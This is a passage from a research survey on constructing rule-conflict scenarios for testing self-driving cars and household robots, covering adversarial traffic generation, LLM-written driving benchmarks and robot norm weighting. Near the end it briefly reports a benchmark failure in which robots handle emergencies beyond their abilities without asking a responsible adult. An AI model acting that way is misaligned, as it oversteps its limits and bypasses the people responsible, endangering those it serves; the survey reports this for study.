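The solution is to search with a fast planner and then apply a more rigorous test to the scenarios the search keeps. The oversized reachable sets described earlier suit this test because they leave out no valid trajectory. Lin and colleagues stop the calculation as soon as the set is empty, so true dilemmas may be quick to confirm. They warn that one of their rewriting steps makes some rules stricter than the originals. They partly compensate for this, but a conflict search should include a check that the stricter wording did not create the conflict.

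### Other road users as adversaries

A search can control another road user throughout the scenario instead of choosing a few numbers at the start. Early versions of this approach rewarded collisions. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that this mixes collisions the tested vehicle should have avoided with ones that no reasonable driving could have prevented. Several systems from 2026 therefore require that the tested vehicle be able to avoid the collision.

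*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the nested search. It inserts an extra vehicle into a recorded drive and searches over that vehicle's trajectory. For each candidate trajectory, an inner test tries a family of ego responses that combine speed changes with sideways movement. A response succeeds if it stays within the drivable area, hits nothing and respects the car's physical limits. The search favours trajectories that would hit the ego on its recorded course but that at least one successful response avoids. The method took 112 seconds of computing per valid scenario, including the camera images, and produced at least one valid scenario for 119 of 150 recordings.

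A small change would turn this into a search for dilemmas. The drivable area comes from what the system labels as road, so a swerve into the oncoming lane probably counts as a successful response. Researchers could rerun the inner test with the lane rule added and keep the scenarios in which every response then fails. Xie and colleagues note that they judge avoidability only within the responses they try. This already makes them reject some solvable scenarios, and the changed search would also mislabel some solvable scenarios as dilemmas.

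*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses a simpler inner test, which reruns each scene with an expert driving policy controlling the ego. This is less suitable for finding conflicts because the policy has built-in priorities. If it brakes in its lane instead of crossing the line, it will hit the pedestrian at 12 metres, and the scene will look unsolvable. A planner that can switch off the rule against crossing the line can find the path that avoids the pedestrian.

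*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the other vehicles to cause failures that are physically avoidable. It estimates how close the tested vehicle is to a collision and measures whether braking and steering could still prevent one. The second measure uses physical limits derived from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance formulas from the company Mobileye. Training normally rewards risk, but switches to making collisions avoidable again whenever this measure falls below a threshold or is about to. Across eight types of traffic scenario, the tested vehicles collided in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method.

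Their other experiments suggest that most of these failures are not dilemmas. In one, they generated 100 left-turn scenes and replayed them with seven driving systems. The CARLA simulator's autopilot collided in 11% of the scenes and one learned controller in 88%, so the controller collided in at least 77 scenes where the autopilot did not. In another, they retrained a driving policy on the generated scenes, and its collision rate on separate test routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. Training can teach a car to avoid collisions, but if a scene forces a conflict, the car will break some rule even after training.

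Ruan and colleagues' feasibility signal covers physics but not traffic law, so some of their scenes could be ones where the only escape is illegal. The same is likely true of *SaFeR* (2026), which learns from recorded data which states still allow the ego vehicle to escape and keeps its adversary from making a collision inevitable. Both methods could supply candidate scenes for a rule-conflict test.

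The adversary's behavior also affects how to interpret the ego's choice. *KG-ASG* (2026) aims to keep its adversarial traffic consistent with the rules and physically possible. If another driver causes the conflict by running a red light, people may excuse the ego for a violation they would otherwise condemn, as the annotators seemed to do when pedestrians walked too close to the car. A search should therefore record which rules the other road users broke, so that researchers can compare conflicts with and without someone else at fault.

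## Writing scenarios with language models

A search can find the distances at which a scenario forces a conflict, but somebody first has to think of the scenario and code it. Describing one car cutting into another's lane takes about 260 lines, according to *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Language models can do both, and can write thousands of situations in which two traffic rules seem to clash. But they work from the wording of the rules, not from what a car can physically do on a given road.

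### From a traffic rule to a simulated street

Deng and colleagues' system turns one sentence of a driving handbook into a scene in the CARLA simulator. GPT-4 first fills in a form with fields for the weather, the road type, markings and signs, each road user's position and behaviour, and the behaviour the rule requires of the ego vehicle. It then compares the form with the rule and corrects any mismatch. Finally, it replaces its own wording with terms from a fixed list, so that "go straight" becomes "go forward". Ordinary code then searches the simulator's maps for a stretch of road that fits the form and places the vehicles on it.

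Deng and colleagues tried this on 98 rules from the Texas Driver Handbook. GPT-4 had every field right for 71 rules after the first step, 73 after the second, which asked it to check its own work, and 90 after the third, which forced it to use a fixed vocabulary.

CARLA could represent only 54 of the 98 rules, even after the team added signs and railway tracks. The team generated 217 scenarios from those rules on eight maps, and about 90% ran without errors. Software engineering students watched videos of 75 scenarios and rated how well each matched its rule. For 50 scenarios, nobody chose either of the two lowest ratings, and the students considered 23 of those a complete match. For the other 25, a third of the sample, at least one student saw a serious mismatch, which is worse than the form-filling results would suggest.

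CARLA causes part of the problem because its map data label most broken lines as solid. This matters little in a test of one rule, but it can remove a dilemma. Participants who see a broken line that they may legally cross can avoid the pedestrian without breaking a rule, even though the scenario file records a solid line and a forced conflict.

### Pairing rules that contradict each other

TARGET handles one rule at a time. *DriveCombo* extends TARGET's pipeline to several rules and produces about 70,000 multiple-choice questions from the driving codes of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. A language model splits each code into atomic rules, each linking one situation to one action, and people verify the result. The model also labels the action, such as overtaking or changing lane, and records whether the rule requires, forbids or merely allows it.

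The program then pairs rules from the same country that concern the same action. A pair counts as a conflict if one rule requires the action and the other forbids it or, for speed rules, if the permitted ranges don't overlap.

*Supplementary Material for DriveCombo*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, includes a conflict between two rules about changing lanes. The ego vehicle is in a lane for traffic going straight on, but its route turns right at the next junction. The lane to its right is only for right turns and contains several closely spaced cars. One rule requires a car turning right to move into the turning lane, while the other forbids lane changes that obstruct other vehicles or force a merge.

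Before anyone writes the scene, a model judges whether the two rules could apply in the same place at the same time. Rules about fog and ice pass because a road can be both foggy and icy. But a worked example in the prompt could mislead the model. In the example, a group of rules about merging is rejected partly because permission and prohibition supposedly cannot coexist, such as when signs permit merging but a solid line prohibits it. A real road could have both, so a model that copied this reasoning would discard real conflicts.

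The right-turn pair passes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the description, the question and four options. Three options are ways of pushing into the right-hand lane, and the fourth is to stay put.

As written, this scenario fails the forced-conflict test described earlier. Suppose three cars take up 30 metres of the turning lane and travel at 50 km/h, with the ego level with the first. If the ego slows to 36 km/h, it drops behind them in about 8 seconds and 77 metres, ignoring the time spent braking, and can then change lanes without obstructing anyone. It could also stay in its lane, drive straight on and turn right later, since the first rule applies only to a car that is turning. Staying in its lane may therefore satisfy both rules, in which case the designer could not infer from that choice which rule takes priority. To force the conflict, the designer would need an unbroken queue to the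 junction and a rule that the ego must turn there.

Pairing rules by action also misses conflicts. When a pedestrian steps out in front of a car, the law requires the car not to hit the pedestrian, but it doesn't specifically require a lane change. The car has to change lane only because it cannot stop in time, which can conflict with a rule against changing lane. Comparing the wording of the two rules would not reveal this conflict, which is probably the most important one for a driving system.

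### What reaches the simulator

Ma and colleagues follow a scenario similar to the right-turn one through the remaining steps. A model converts the text into a structured description, using a format based on TARGET's, and then checks and aligns it. A program converts the result into a file for CARLA, where a camera at the front of the ego vehicle captures four frames for each question. Several details of the scenario change during these steps.

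| In the text | In the structured description |
|---|---|
| The ego is in the leftmost of three lanes | The ego is "behind" the junction, with no lane given |
| The junction is 200 metres ahead | No distance |
| Cars in the adjacent lanes travel at similar speeds | Three cars are to the right of the ego, and another is in front of the junction |
| The ego must reach the rightmost lane | The expected behaviour is to go forward and keep lane |
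| No weather or time of day | A sunny day |

The expected behaviour contradicts both the text, which requires two lane changes, and another line of the same description, in which the ego turns right. A tester who used this expected behaviour would fail a car for following the scenario. In the final file, the three cars to the right of the ego are labelled "cross traffic". If that label is accurate, cars that should be driving beside the ego are crossing its path instead, and nothing prevents the ego from changing lanes.

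The missing distance matters just as much, because a program that picks any legal starting position will usually miss a conflict band as narrow as the one in the pedestrian example. Deng and colleagues left exact coordinates out of their format to keep it simple enough for a model to fill in reliably. It would make more sense for the language model to propose the rules and layout, and for a search like the one in the previous section to choose the distances.

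### Scores on the conflict questions

*DriveCombo* reports results for 14 models. The best, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% of the single-rule questions correctly but only 44.2% of the conflict questions. Guessing would give 25%, and the weakest model, Qwen3-VL 2B, scored 25.1%. When a written description replaced the images, GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts rose only to 47.4%, so trouble interpreting images explains little of the gap. Its score fell to 34.8% when a scene involved five rules instead of two.

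All 14 models date from 2024 or 2025. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best models could do by late 2026.

Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on 100 questions from each of the five difficulty levels. If that figure pools the levels, their accuracy on conflicts alone could be as low as 90%, which would still be about twice the best model's. The quality checks suggest that the paper's explanation, that the models are bad at resolving conflicts between rules, accounts for only part of this gap.

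A question enters the benchmark only if GPT-5 pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all accept it. If any of them rejects it, Claude writes another. The three judges see the answer and an explanation of it. When the same models took the finished test, they picked the official answer to the conflict questions only 43 to 44% of the time, even though they had approved those answers. This doesn't prove that the answers are wrong, because checking an answer is easier than finding one, and the human scores count in the answers' favour. But it does show that approval by these models is weak evidence that an answer is right.

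Claude also judges the questions it writes. There is no sign that this raised its own test score, since GPT-5 pro scored slightly higher. The greater risk is that Claude overlooks the same mistakes when judging that it makes when writing. Rewriting a question until all the judges accept it also favours mistakes that none of them can detect.

Human experts review a random 5% of the accepted questions, or about 3,500 if the final set has 70,000. That sample is large enough to estimate the error rate, but nearly all the errors stay in the set. If 4% of the questions were faulty, the set would contain 2,800 faulty questions, and the reviewers would see about 140 of them.

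A separate check covers the earlier stages, from labelling the rules to writing the structured description. The same three models score each output from 0 to 1, and a person intervenes if the average is below 0.6. An output can pass despite one very low score, since scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63.

### Where the correct answers come from

For the conflict questions, the prompt to Claude specifies which rule must take priority. From highest to lowest, the order is pedestrians' safety, emergency vehicles, people directing traffic on the spot, traffic lights, signs, road markings, right of way between road users, defensive driving and emergency exceptions. Ma and colleagues cite China's road traffic safety law and its implementing regulations for this order. They describe no separate order for the other four countries, but they do keep each country's rules apart and tell the tested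 models which country's law applies.

Scores by country can't show whether the Chinese order suits the other codes. The six commercial models averaged 42.7% on American conflicts, 42.4% on Chinese ones and 37.3% on Japanese ones. But they also scored 12 percentage points lower on Japan's single-rule questions than on the American ones, so they may know Japanese traffic law less well.

The order leaves many cases open. In another of the benchmark's conflicts, a crash blocks the ego's lane, traffic cones surround the wreck, and a solid line separates the ego from the next lane. One rule forbids crossing the line, but another requires a lane change when an accident or temporary traffic control changes the permitted direction of travel. If the cones count as direction on the spot, they outrank the line and the ego should cross it. If the crash counts as an emergency exception, that exception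 ranks last and the ego should wait. Although the order is meant to be fixed, the answer depends on how the model that writes the question classifies the cones.

The order can also give a dangerous answer. Ma and colleagues mention a minimum speed of 110 km/h on expressways and a maximum of 30 km/h when visibility is below 50 metres. These ranges don't overlap, so the method labels the rules a conflict. Most drivers would treat the fog rule as an exception to the minimum. But if the minimum comes from a sign and the fog rule counts as defensive driving, the minimum ranks above the fog rule. A car travelling at 110 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs 58 metres to stop, which is farther than its driver can see. The judges might well reject such a question, but they would have to overrule the order to do so.

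The prompt also causes difficulty by asking for borderline scenes that do not fully satisfy the conditions of any rule. This makes the questions harder, but it also makes the reason for an answer unclear. Someone who waits behind the crash may rank the solid line above the duty to change lane, or may think that a few cones do not alter the direction of travel. In a study of priorities, every rule should clearly apply, so that the only decision is which one to break.

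This is not a serious fault in an exam about traffic law, which needs an answer key, but it means researchers can't use the key to learn what people prefer. If they fitted a priority order to these answers, they would recover the nine steps, plus some noise where the model misclassified a rule. Adding questions would reduce the noise but provide no information about people's preferences.

Training a model on the questions has the same limitation. *DriveCombo*'s best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-VL 8B, initially scored 35.0% on conflicts. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 36.8%, and letting it look up passages in the official rule books raised it to 40.9%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training questions then raised it to 60.2%. The published test prompt doesn't include the priority order, so the model plausibly learned the order from the training answers. But that can't explain all of the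 improvement, because fine-tuning also raised its single-rule score from 75.8% to 90.3%. The training set also included every atomic rule, so the test measures how the model handles new questions about familiar rules.

The human scores don't show that people share the priority order either. The drivers took a test with right answers, and the paper doesn't report whether they saw the order first. Many may not have needed it, since a careful driver would reject the three aggressive options in the right-turn example without comparing any rules. The scenarios would be more useful for learning priorities if researchers removed the answer key, confirmed that the driver couldn't avoid breaking a rule, and offered people one sensible way of breaking each rule.

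### Scenarios from collision reports

Scenarios can also be based on collision reports, which describe situations that actually happened. Chang and colleagues based their 27 near-accident scenarios on self-driving car reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They condensed each report into a paragraph and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guide to the Scenic language and three examples. The model wrote each program in about 30 seconds, and most needed only minor corrections by hand. This is a simpler version of the approach in ScenicNL, a 2024 system that breaks the task into parts and improves the program through repeated feedback.

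Errors remained, mostly in complicated spatial relations and behaviours. People can correct these errors in 27 programs, but not in 70,000. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, adds that models misread accident reports when an action is only implied. For example, a report that a car was hit while waiting to turn implies that it had stopped.

The prompt also requires Gemini to put every scenario on the same simulator map. This probably prevents some coding errors, but it can remove the walls or parked cars that forced the conflict. Collision reports rarely establish whether the car had a lawful option, so even a faithful reconstruction needs the forced-conflict test.

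*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) generates scenarios from the text and sketches of 100 crashes in a US federal database. It then checks each simulated run against California traffic rules, such as yielding at junctions and stopping at red lights. These checks could help find rule conflicts, because a program could rerun them on every alternative trajectory.

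### Common errors and checks for them

Many other systems turn text into driving scenarios. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) retrieves relevant material to help a model write Scenic programs and improves them over several rounds. *AnchorDrive* (2026) uses a language model to play out a dangerous scene and a diffusion model to regenerate the trajectories. Others listed in *PlannerForge* (2026) extract scenarios from recorded drives or produce traffic for whole road networks. These tools are mostly designed to produce realistic or dangerous traffic, so anyone using them to build dilemmas has to add their own checks.

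| Error | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The rules conflict in words but not on the road | Search for a trajectory that obeys both | Manoeuvres outside the planner's model |
| Road users are in the wrong places | Read their positions back from the simulator and compare them with the text | Relations that the text leaves vague |
| The settings are stereotyped | Count how often each conflict appears with each road type, weather and time of day | Features that nobody thought to count |
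| One model family writes and judges | Have people and other models answer without seeing the key | Mistakes that they all share |

A language model can also help check for conflicts that exist only in words. A researcher can show it the scenario without the answer options and ask for an action that obeys both rules. In the right-turn example, it might suggest slowing down and joining behind the queue, which a simulator can test. One action that obeys both rules in the simulator is enough to remove the scenario from the set. If the model has no suggestion, the scenario still needs a proper search for such an action.

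*LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) counts a scenario as successful if the code runs and the requested type of collision occurs. That test is reasonable for making crash videos but not enough for rule-conflict scenarios, because an unavoidable crash doesn't present a dilemma.

Spatial errors often come from code that runs without errors. The *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (2025) describes models that mix up the two objects in a relation, so that a program wrongly searches for a bus to the left of a cyclist. It fixes this by explaining in the prompt what each position in the function means. GPT-4 made a similar error in work by Deng and colleagues, recording the junction as in front of the ego when the format required the ego to be recorded as behind the junction. Clearer prompts should make these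 errors rarer, and reading the positions back from the simulator catches the ones that remain. The survey of generative AI for testing mentions one approach that returns simulation results to the model so that it can correct itself.

Stereotyped settings are harder to notice because each scenario looks fine by itself. If the text doesn't mention the weather, a model tends to fill in something ordinary, like the sunny day in the structured description above. The opposite also happens, as in one of Ma and colleagues' questions, which relies on a speed limit for thick fog although its scene contains no fog. If every ambulance appears at a junction in daylight, nobody can tell whether people's answers depend on the ambulance or the junction, and the priorities fitted to those answers may be skewed.

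Choosing the settings before the model writes is safer. *AgentDrive* (2026) spreads 300,000 model-written scenarios over seven fixed categories, including road layout, driver behaviour and traffic density. A study of priorities would need to add the pair of conflicting rules as an eighth category, and could use a covering array to keep the number of combinations manageable. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) measures variety by the distance between scenarios. That distance helps to find near-copies but, like the Hamming distance described earlier, doesn't measure which rules conflict.

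Answering the questions without the key is the most useful check on the judges, but it also takes the most work. On *DriveCombo*'s conflict questions, even the best model would disagree with the key more than half the time. Discarding all of these questions would remove many good ones, so people would have to review the disagreements. They would learn most from a sample that included every pair of rules, since a random 5% could contain hundreds of questions about traffic lights and few or none about a rare conflict.

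## Building norm conflicts for household robots

Driving scenarios start from existing written rules, but most household norms are unwritten, so the designer has to write them down before building conflicts between them. A family may post a few rules, but it rarely records that a robot should stay quiet during phone calls, or that the robot may mention a doctor's appointment to a spouse but not to a guest.

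Traffic rules mostly limit a car's position and speed, which a simulator can measure. Household norms cover privacy, authority (whose instructions count), courtesy and care, and they often depend on what people know or want. Someone has to script those details, such as whether a resident minds being seen. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) combines eight categories of robot values with ten household norms, both from earlier research. Privacy appears in both lists, so the combined list has 17 entries, or 136 possible pairs.

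A household robot also has more ways to act than a car. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated robot 13 commands, including searching a room, knocking on a door, handing over an object and speaking. Speech matters most when designing a dilemma, because a robot can get out of many conflicts by asking, warning or promising to come back later.

### A vacuum robot with four norms

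The clearest worked example is still Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum robot. It shares two rooms with one person, who moves to the other room with probability 0.125 at each time step.

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are talking | G (¬talk U ¬talking), for every person | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
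| Don't injure people or let them be injured | G ¬injured, for every person | 40,000 |

The cleaning norm is impossible to obey because the person keeps making messes. A planner that scored plans only by their chance of obeying every norm would give them all zero, so a plan that left a mess for a minute would score the same as one that left it for a year.

Letting the robot suspend a norm, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight, solves this problem. At each step the robot picks an ordinary action and marks each norm "keep" or "suspend". Suspending a norm freezes the automaton that tracks it, so nothing in that step counts as a breach of that norm. A penalty t steps in the future is multiplied by 0.99 to the power t. After each step the robot also reviews its history to find the lowest-penalty set of suspensions consistent with what has happened. With only the cleaning norm, the robot occasionally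 stops to recharge, because a short suspension carries a smaller penalty than a flat battery and permanently dirty rooms.

In the puddle scenario, water on the floor would damage the robot but is harmless to people. The puddle holds three units of dirt and loses one per step by evaporation. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97, while the penalty for vacuuming is 200 for the damage, so the robot waits. The choice is made easier because the vacuum also removes only one unit per step, so using it would save at most one step of dirty floor.

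In the broken-glass scenario, vacuuming up the glass damages the robot, and the glass injures the person each time they walk in. The glass doesn't go away by itself, and the robot can't warn anyone. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries an expected penalty of at least 5,001, with 1 for the dirt and 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,000 for the injury. The penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot vacuums.

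The phone-call scenario has the same glass, but now the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone in the other room. Reaching them takes one step, and there is a 0.8 chance that they are still talking by then, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass where it is, and the penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and doesn't vacuum.

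In the broken-glass scenario, the robot could not protect both itself and the person. Adding the "warn" action removes that conflict, even though the glass and the weights are unchanged. The robot's safety now conflicts only with keeping the floor clean and avoiding a possible interruption. A designer who forgot that the robot had a loudspeaker would record a conflict between the robot's safety and the person's that did not exist.

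The result also depends on how much future violations are discounted, since nearly all of the 103.96 comes from the dirty floor. If the multiplier were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the same plan's total would be 3.98 + 200 = 203.98, and the robot would vacuum after all. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether a future violation should count for less than a present one.

### Working back from choices to weights

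Suppose a researcher knows every weight except w, the one for human safety, and watches the robot vacuum up the glass. By the one-step comparison,

1 + 0.125w > 200, so w > 199 / 0.125 = 1,592.

The true weight is 25 times that bound. A robot with a weight of 2,000 or 4 billion would do the same thing, so watching the scene again gives no new information about the weight.

The researcher can learn more by changing the chance that the person walks in. If that chance is p and the weight is w, the robot vacuums when 1 + pw exceeds 200. With a weight of 40,000, the choice flips at p = 199 / 40,000, or about 0.5%.

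| Chance of entering per step | Cost of leaving the glass for one step | Choice | What it shows about w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5,001 | Vacuum | Above 1,592 |
| 1% | 401 | Vacuum | Above 19,900 |
| 0.6% | 241 | Vacuum | Above 33,167 |
| 0.4% | 161 | Leave | Below 49,750 |
| 0.1% | 41 | Leave | Below 199,000 |

The scenarios at 0.4% and 0.6% alone place the weight between about 33,000 and 50,000. The most dramatic scenario, in which the person is certain to step on the glass, would show only that the weight exceeds 199.

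The phone call has the same weakness. If the courtesy weight is the unknown one, seeing the robot interrupt shows only that this weight is below about 126, and its true value is 5.

These figures use the one-step comparison, which Kasenberg and Scheutz give as a simple lower bound. Their planner adds up discounted penalties over the whole future. If the robot never removes the glass, the total penalty is 100 for the dirty floor and about 6.5w for the expected injuries, so vacuuming has the lower penalty once w exceeds about 15. For a robot that plans this way, the choice flips at a chance of about 0.0025% per step instead of 0.5%. A researcher who observed that flip and applied the one-step formula would estimate the weight at about 8 million, 200 times too high.

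The easiest remedy is to give the scenario a definite end. If a neighbour will clear the glass after one step, the one-step comparison is correct, and nobody has to guess how far ahead the robot looks.

### Norm conflicts in current household benchmarks

Researchers now have plenty of simulated homes, including VirtualHome, AI2-THOR and OmniGibson, which runs the BEHAVIOR household tasks. Most benchmarks built on them test whether a robot is safe or considerate. These tests need a right answer, and the easiest way to guarantee one is to use norms that don't conflict.

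*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) deliberately pairs an ordinary goal with an unstated norm, such as waiting in a queue or staying out of a private room, in 550 scenarios in a simulator called TongSim. Each scenario comes with a verified sequence of actions that satisfies both. Three planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance rose when the prompt mentioned the norm, so many of the violations probably came from overlooking the norm rather than ranking the goal above it. A deadline could turn some of these scenarios into conflicts, for example if the queue moves too slowly for the robot to collect a prescription before the pharmacy closes.

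*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 tasks adapted from BEHAVIOR, with 388 safety risks, such as a plate that turns out to be dirty when the robot opens the cupboard. People ran a reference plan for each task in the simulator to confirm that it completed the task and dealt with every risk. Prompting models to think about safety first made them 9.3% safer on average but reduced their task success by 9.4%. Since every task had a plan that satisfied both norms, the drop reflects the models' planning rather than a trade-off between the norms.

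The benchmark ties each safety condition to an action, which is worth copying. For example, a plate must be clean before the robot puts an apple on it. A check of only the final state would pass a robot that wiped the plate afterwards.

Dangerous instructions create conflicts because a robot told to break a vase, for example, can't both obey and protect the household's property. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) puts 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones into AI2-THOR. The best of nine agents refused 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions, and six refused none. This shows little about how the agents weigh obedience against damage, because an agent that doesn't recognise a hazard can't weigh it. Recognition is only part of the problem, though. The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, AGENTSAFE,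 in which even models with strong perception almost never refused.

Simulators can also lack the states that a norm refers to. AI2-THOR has no "wet" state, for instance, so a program can't check whether a robot has broken a norm against spilling water on the floor.

Privacy tests often give a model an instruction that conflicts with keeping a secret. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) presents EAPrivacy, a text-based benchmark. In one scenario, a model learns that someone has hidden a gift and then receives an order to move everything off the desk, which conflicts with the secret if taken literally. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort chose an acceptable action every time from a list of three, two of which were acceptable. When it had to write its own plan, it handled or revealed the private item in 78% of trials. GPT-5 is now an old model,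 but the difference still matters for test design. A list of options can remind an agent of a norm it would otherwise miss, so the two formats may produce different results about which rule takes priority.

In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) staged similar conflicts in a modified VirtualHome, with video and speech instead of text. Models had to select exactly the two acceptable actions out of three. The best model did so in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for random selection.

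EAPrivacy also includes emergencies, such as a cry for help from a neighbour's flat. Calling the authorities intrudes on the neighbour, so the norms conflict, but Shen and colleagues chose cases in which they consider the right decision unambiguous. Such a case gives only a loose bound, as the glass at 12.5% does. Their five raters were also familiar with American norms, and people from another culture might set the threshold elsewhere.

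*RobotValues* comes closest to measuring an open preference, since its main task has no right answer. It has 8,707 household images with about seven possible actions each. Ten models used in robotics favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. However, the scenes don't force the robot to choose between values. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman crouches against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor and then sit with her, or talk to her while it mops.

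The value labels are another weak point. Language models wrote the reactions of the people affected and then extracted the value that each action served. If the action labelled "privacy" often means leaving the room, a model may avoid it because it looks unhelpful. When Han and colleagues told the models to prioritise a value other than their default choice, the models picked a matching action only 13% to 25% of the time, while random choice would score about 20%.

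*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about images and text. One text-only part covers dilemmas, such as a machine that must make as many paper clips as possible and may not refuse. The method of producing cases is more useful for household robots than the cases themselves. A language model takes a rule, invents a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, amends the rule and tries again. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring humans would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery. Each situation is a candidate conflict between the rule and whatever norm seems to outweigh it. The follow-up, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), adds video and draws on injury reports, but it tests compliance with safety constraints more than the ranking of norms.

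In *LUDIUS*, a robot acts in simulated homes over 750 scored episodes while the residents react to it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 83.5% of all episodes and 77% of those that focus on several people at once. Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome. In one, Theo asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from Aria, who later asks about it. The robot fails if it reveals the secret, hints at it or lies. It passes if it tactfully declines to discuss the subject, which satisfies both secrecy and honesty. Rewarding that answer makes sense in a test of social skill, but it means the episode can't show which of the two rules takes priority.

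Kim and colleagues also reversed the house rules in 11 episodes about a family's Lunar New Year, so that children, for example, were served before elders. Models passed 57 runs under the original rules and 56 of the same 57 under the reversed rules. If a scenario includes a house rule that ranks the two norms, the robot's choice will mostly show that it can follow that rule.

| Source | Do the norms truly conflict? | Who set the right answer? | Does a robot act? |
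|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No | The designers, with a checker for each type of task | A model writes a sequence of actions |
| Lu and colleagues | No | GPT-4o drafted the conditions and people verified the plans | Yes, in OmniGibson |
| Yin and colleagues | Yes, between obedience and safety in the explicitly hazardous tasks | GPT-4 wrote the tasks and people reviewed them | Yes, in AI2-THOR |
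| Shen and colleagues | Yes, if the order is literal, and in the emergencies | The designers, with ratings from five people | No, a model answers or plans in text |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, if the order is literal | The designers | No, a model selects from a list |
| Han and colleagues | Not necessarily | Nobody, in the main task | No, a model selects from a list |
| Sermanet and colleagues | Only in the dilemmas, and only in words | Language models, with human votes on some labels | No, a model answers questions |
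| Kim and colleagues | Requests compete, but one outcome is appropriate | GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the criteria and people checked them | Yes, in a custom simulator |

None of these combines a forced conflict, an open answer and a robot that acts. A researcher who wants all three has to build the scenarios, but can reuse the simulators and some of the scenes.

### Building one conflict

Suppose Ruth, who is 80, is in the bathroom with the door shut, and the robot hears a thud. The privacy norm is G (enter → invited), meaning that the robot goes in only if Ruth invites it. The care norm is G (fallen → F[0,120] helped), meaning that someone who falls gets help within 120 seconds. A designer could build the conflict as follows:

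1. Write both norms as conditions that the simulator can check.
2. Set up the scene so that both apply. Here, Ruth has fallen and is unconscious.
3. Find a plan that obeys each norm alone. Staying in the hall obeys the privacy norm, and going in to help obeys the care norm.
4. Look for an escape that obeys both norms, such as asking, waiting, warning or fetching someone.
5. Show the scene to people who haven't seen the intended options, ask them for other escapes, and run every suggestion in the simulator.
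6. Close each escape with a fact about the scene, or drop the scenario.
7. Remove any house rule that already ranks the two norms.
8. Choose a number to vary, such as the chance that Ruth has fallen.
9. Record the available actions, what the robot knows and when the scenario ends, and leave the right answer blank.

The search for escapes takes the most work.

| Escape | Why it might work | What closes it |
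|---|---|---|
| Ask through the door | Ruth may invite the robot in | She doesn't answer |
| Warn her that it will come in unless she objects | Her silence might count as an invitation | The norm requires a spoken invitation |
| Wait | She may come out unhurt | She has fallen and needs help within two minutes |
| Fetch someone she trusts | That person can go in | Nobody else is home |
| Call an ambulance | Help comes without the robot going in | It takes ten minutes |
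| Rely on an earlier agreement | Ruth may have said what to do after a fall | The robot arrived that morning |

A robot that goes in with its camera off still enters uninvited, so turning the camera off doesn't avoid the conflict. It does make the violation milder, and the designer can keep it as a third option.

A computer can check every short plan, but not every long one. The 13 commands in *LUDIUS* make 28,561 sequences of four commands and about 816 million sequences of eight, before counting the choice of object. Nobody can list every sentence the robot might say, either. The fifth step therefore relies on other people's ideas. Kasenberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Philippa Foot, who wrote that an agent facing a dilemma should first "rack his brains for a way out". This advice suits designers even better because they have time to think.

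Running the suggestions matters because some escapes depend on details of the simulator. In the phone-call scenario, the person doesn't change rooms while talking, so the robot could wait beside them and give its warning when the call ends. That is safe only if the warning takes effect before the person can next walk away.

If an action would let the robot avoid the conflict, it is better to add a fact to the scene that rules the action out than to remove the action from the robot's abilities. If the instructions state that the robot can't speak, participants may wonder why, or answer as if it could. But the added facts also change the scenario in other ways. If Ruth doesn't answer, she is more likely to have fallen. If no one else is home, the robot is solely responsible, which may make people more willing to excuse it for going in.

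Leaving the robot a way to avoid the conflict causes a different problem, because its choice may not show which rule it puts first. The most common safety failure in *LUDIUS* was that the robot tried to handle an emergency beyond its abilities without asking a responsible adult at home for help. If Ruth's daughter were in the next room and the robot went in alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether it gave privacy a low priority or didn't consider asking the daughter for help.

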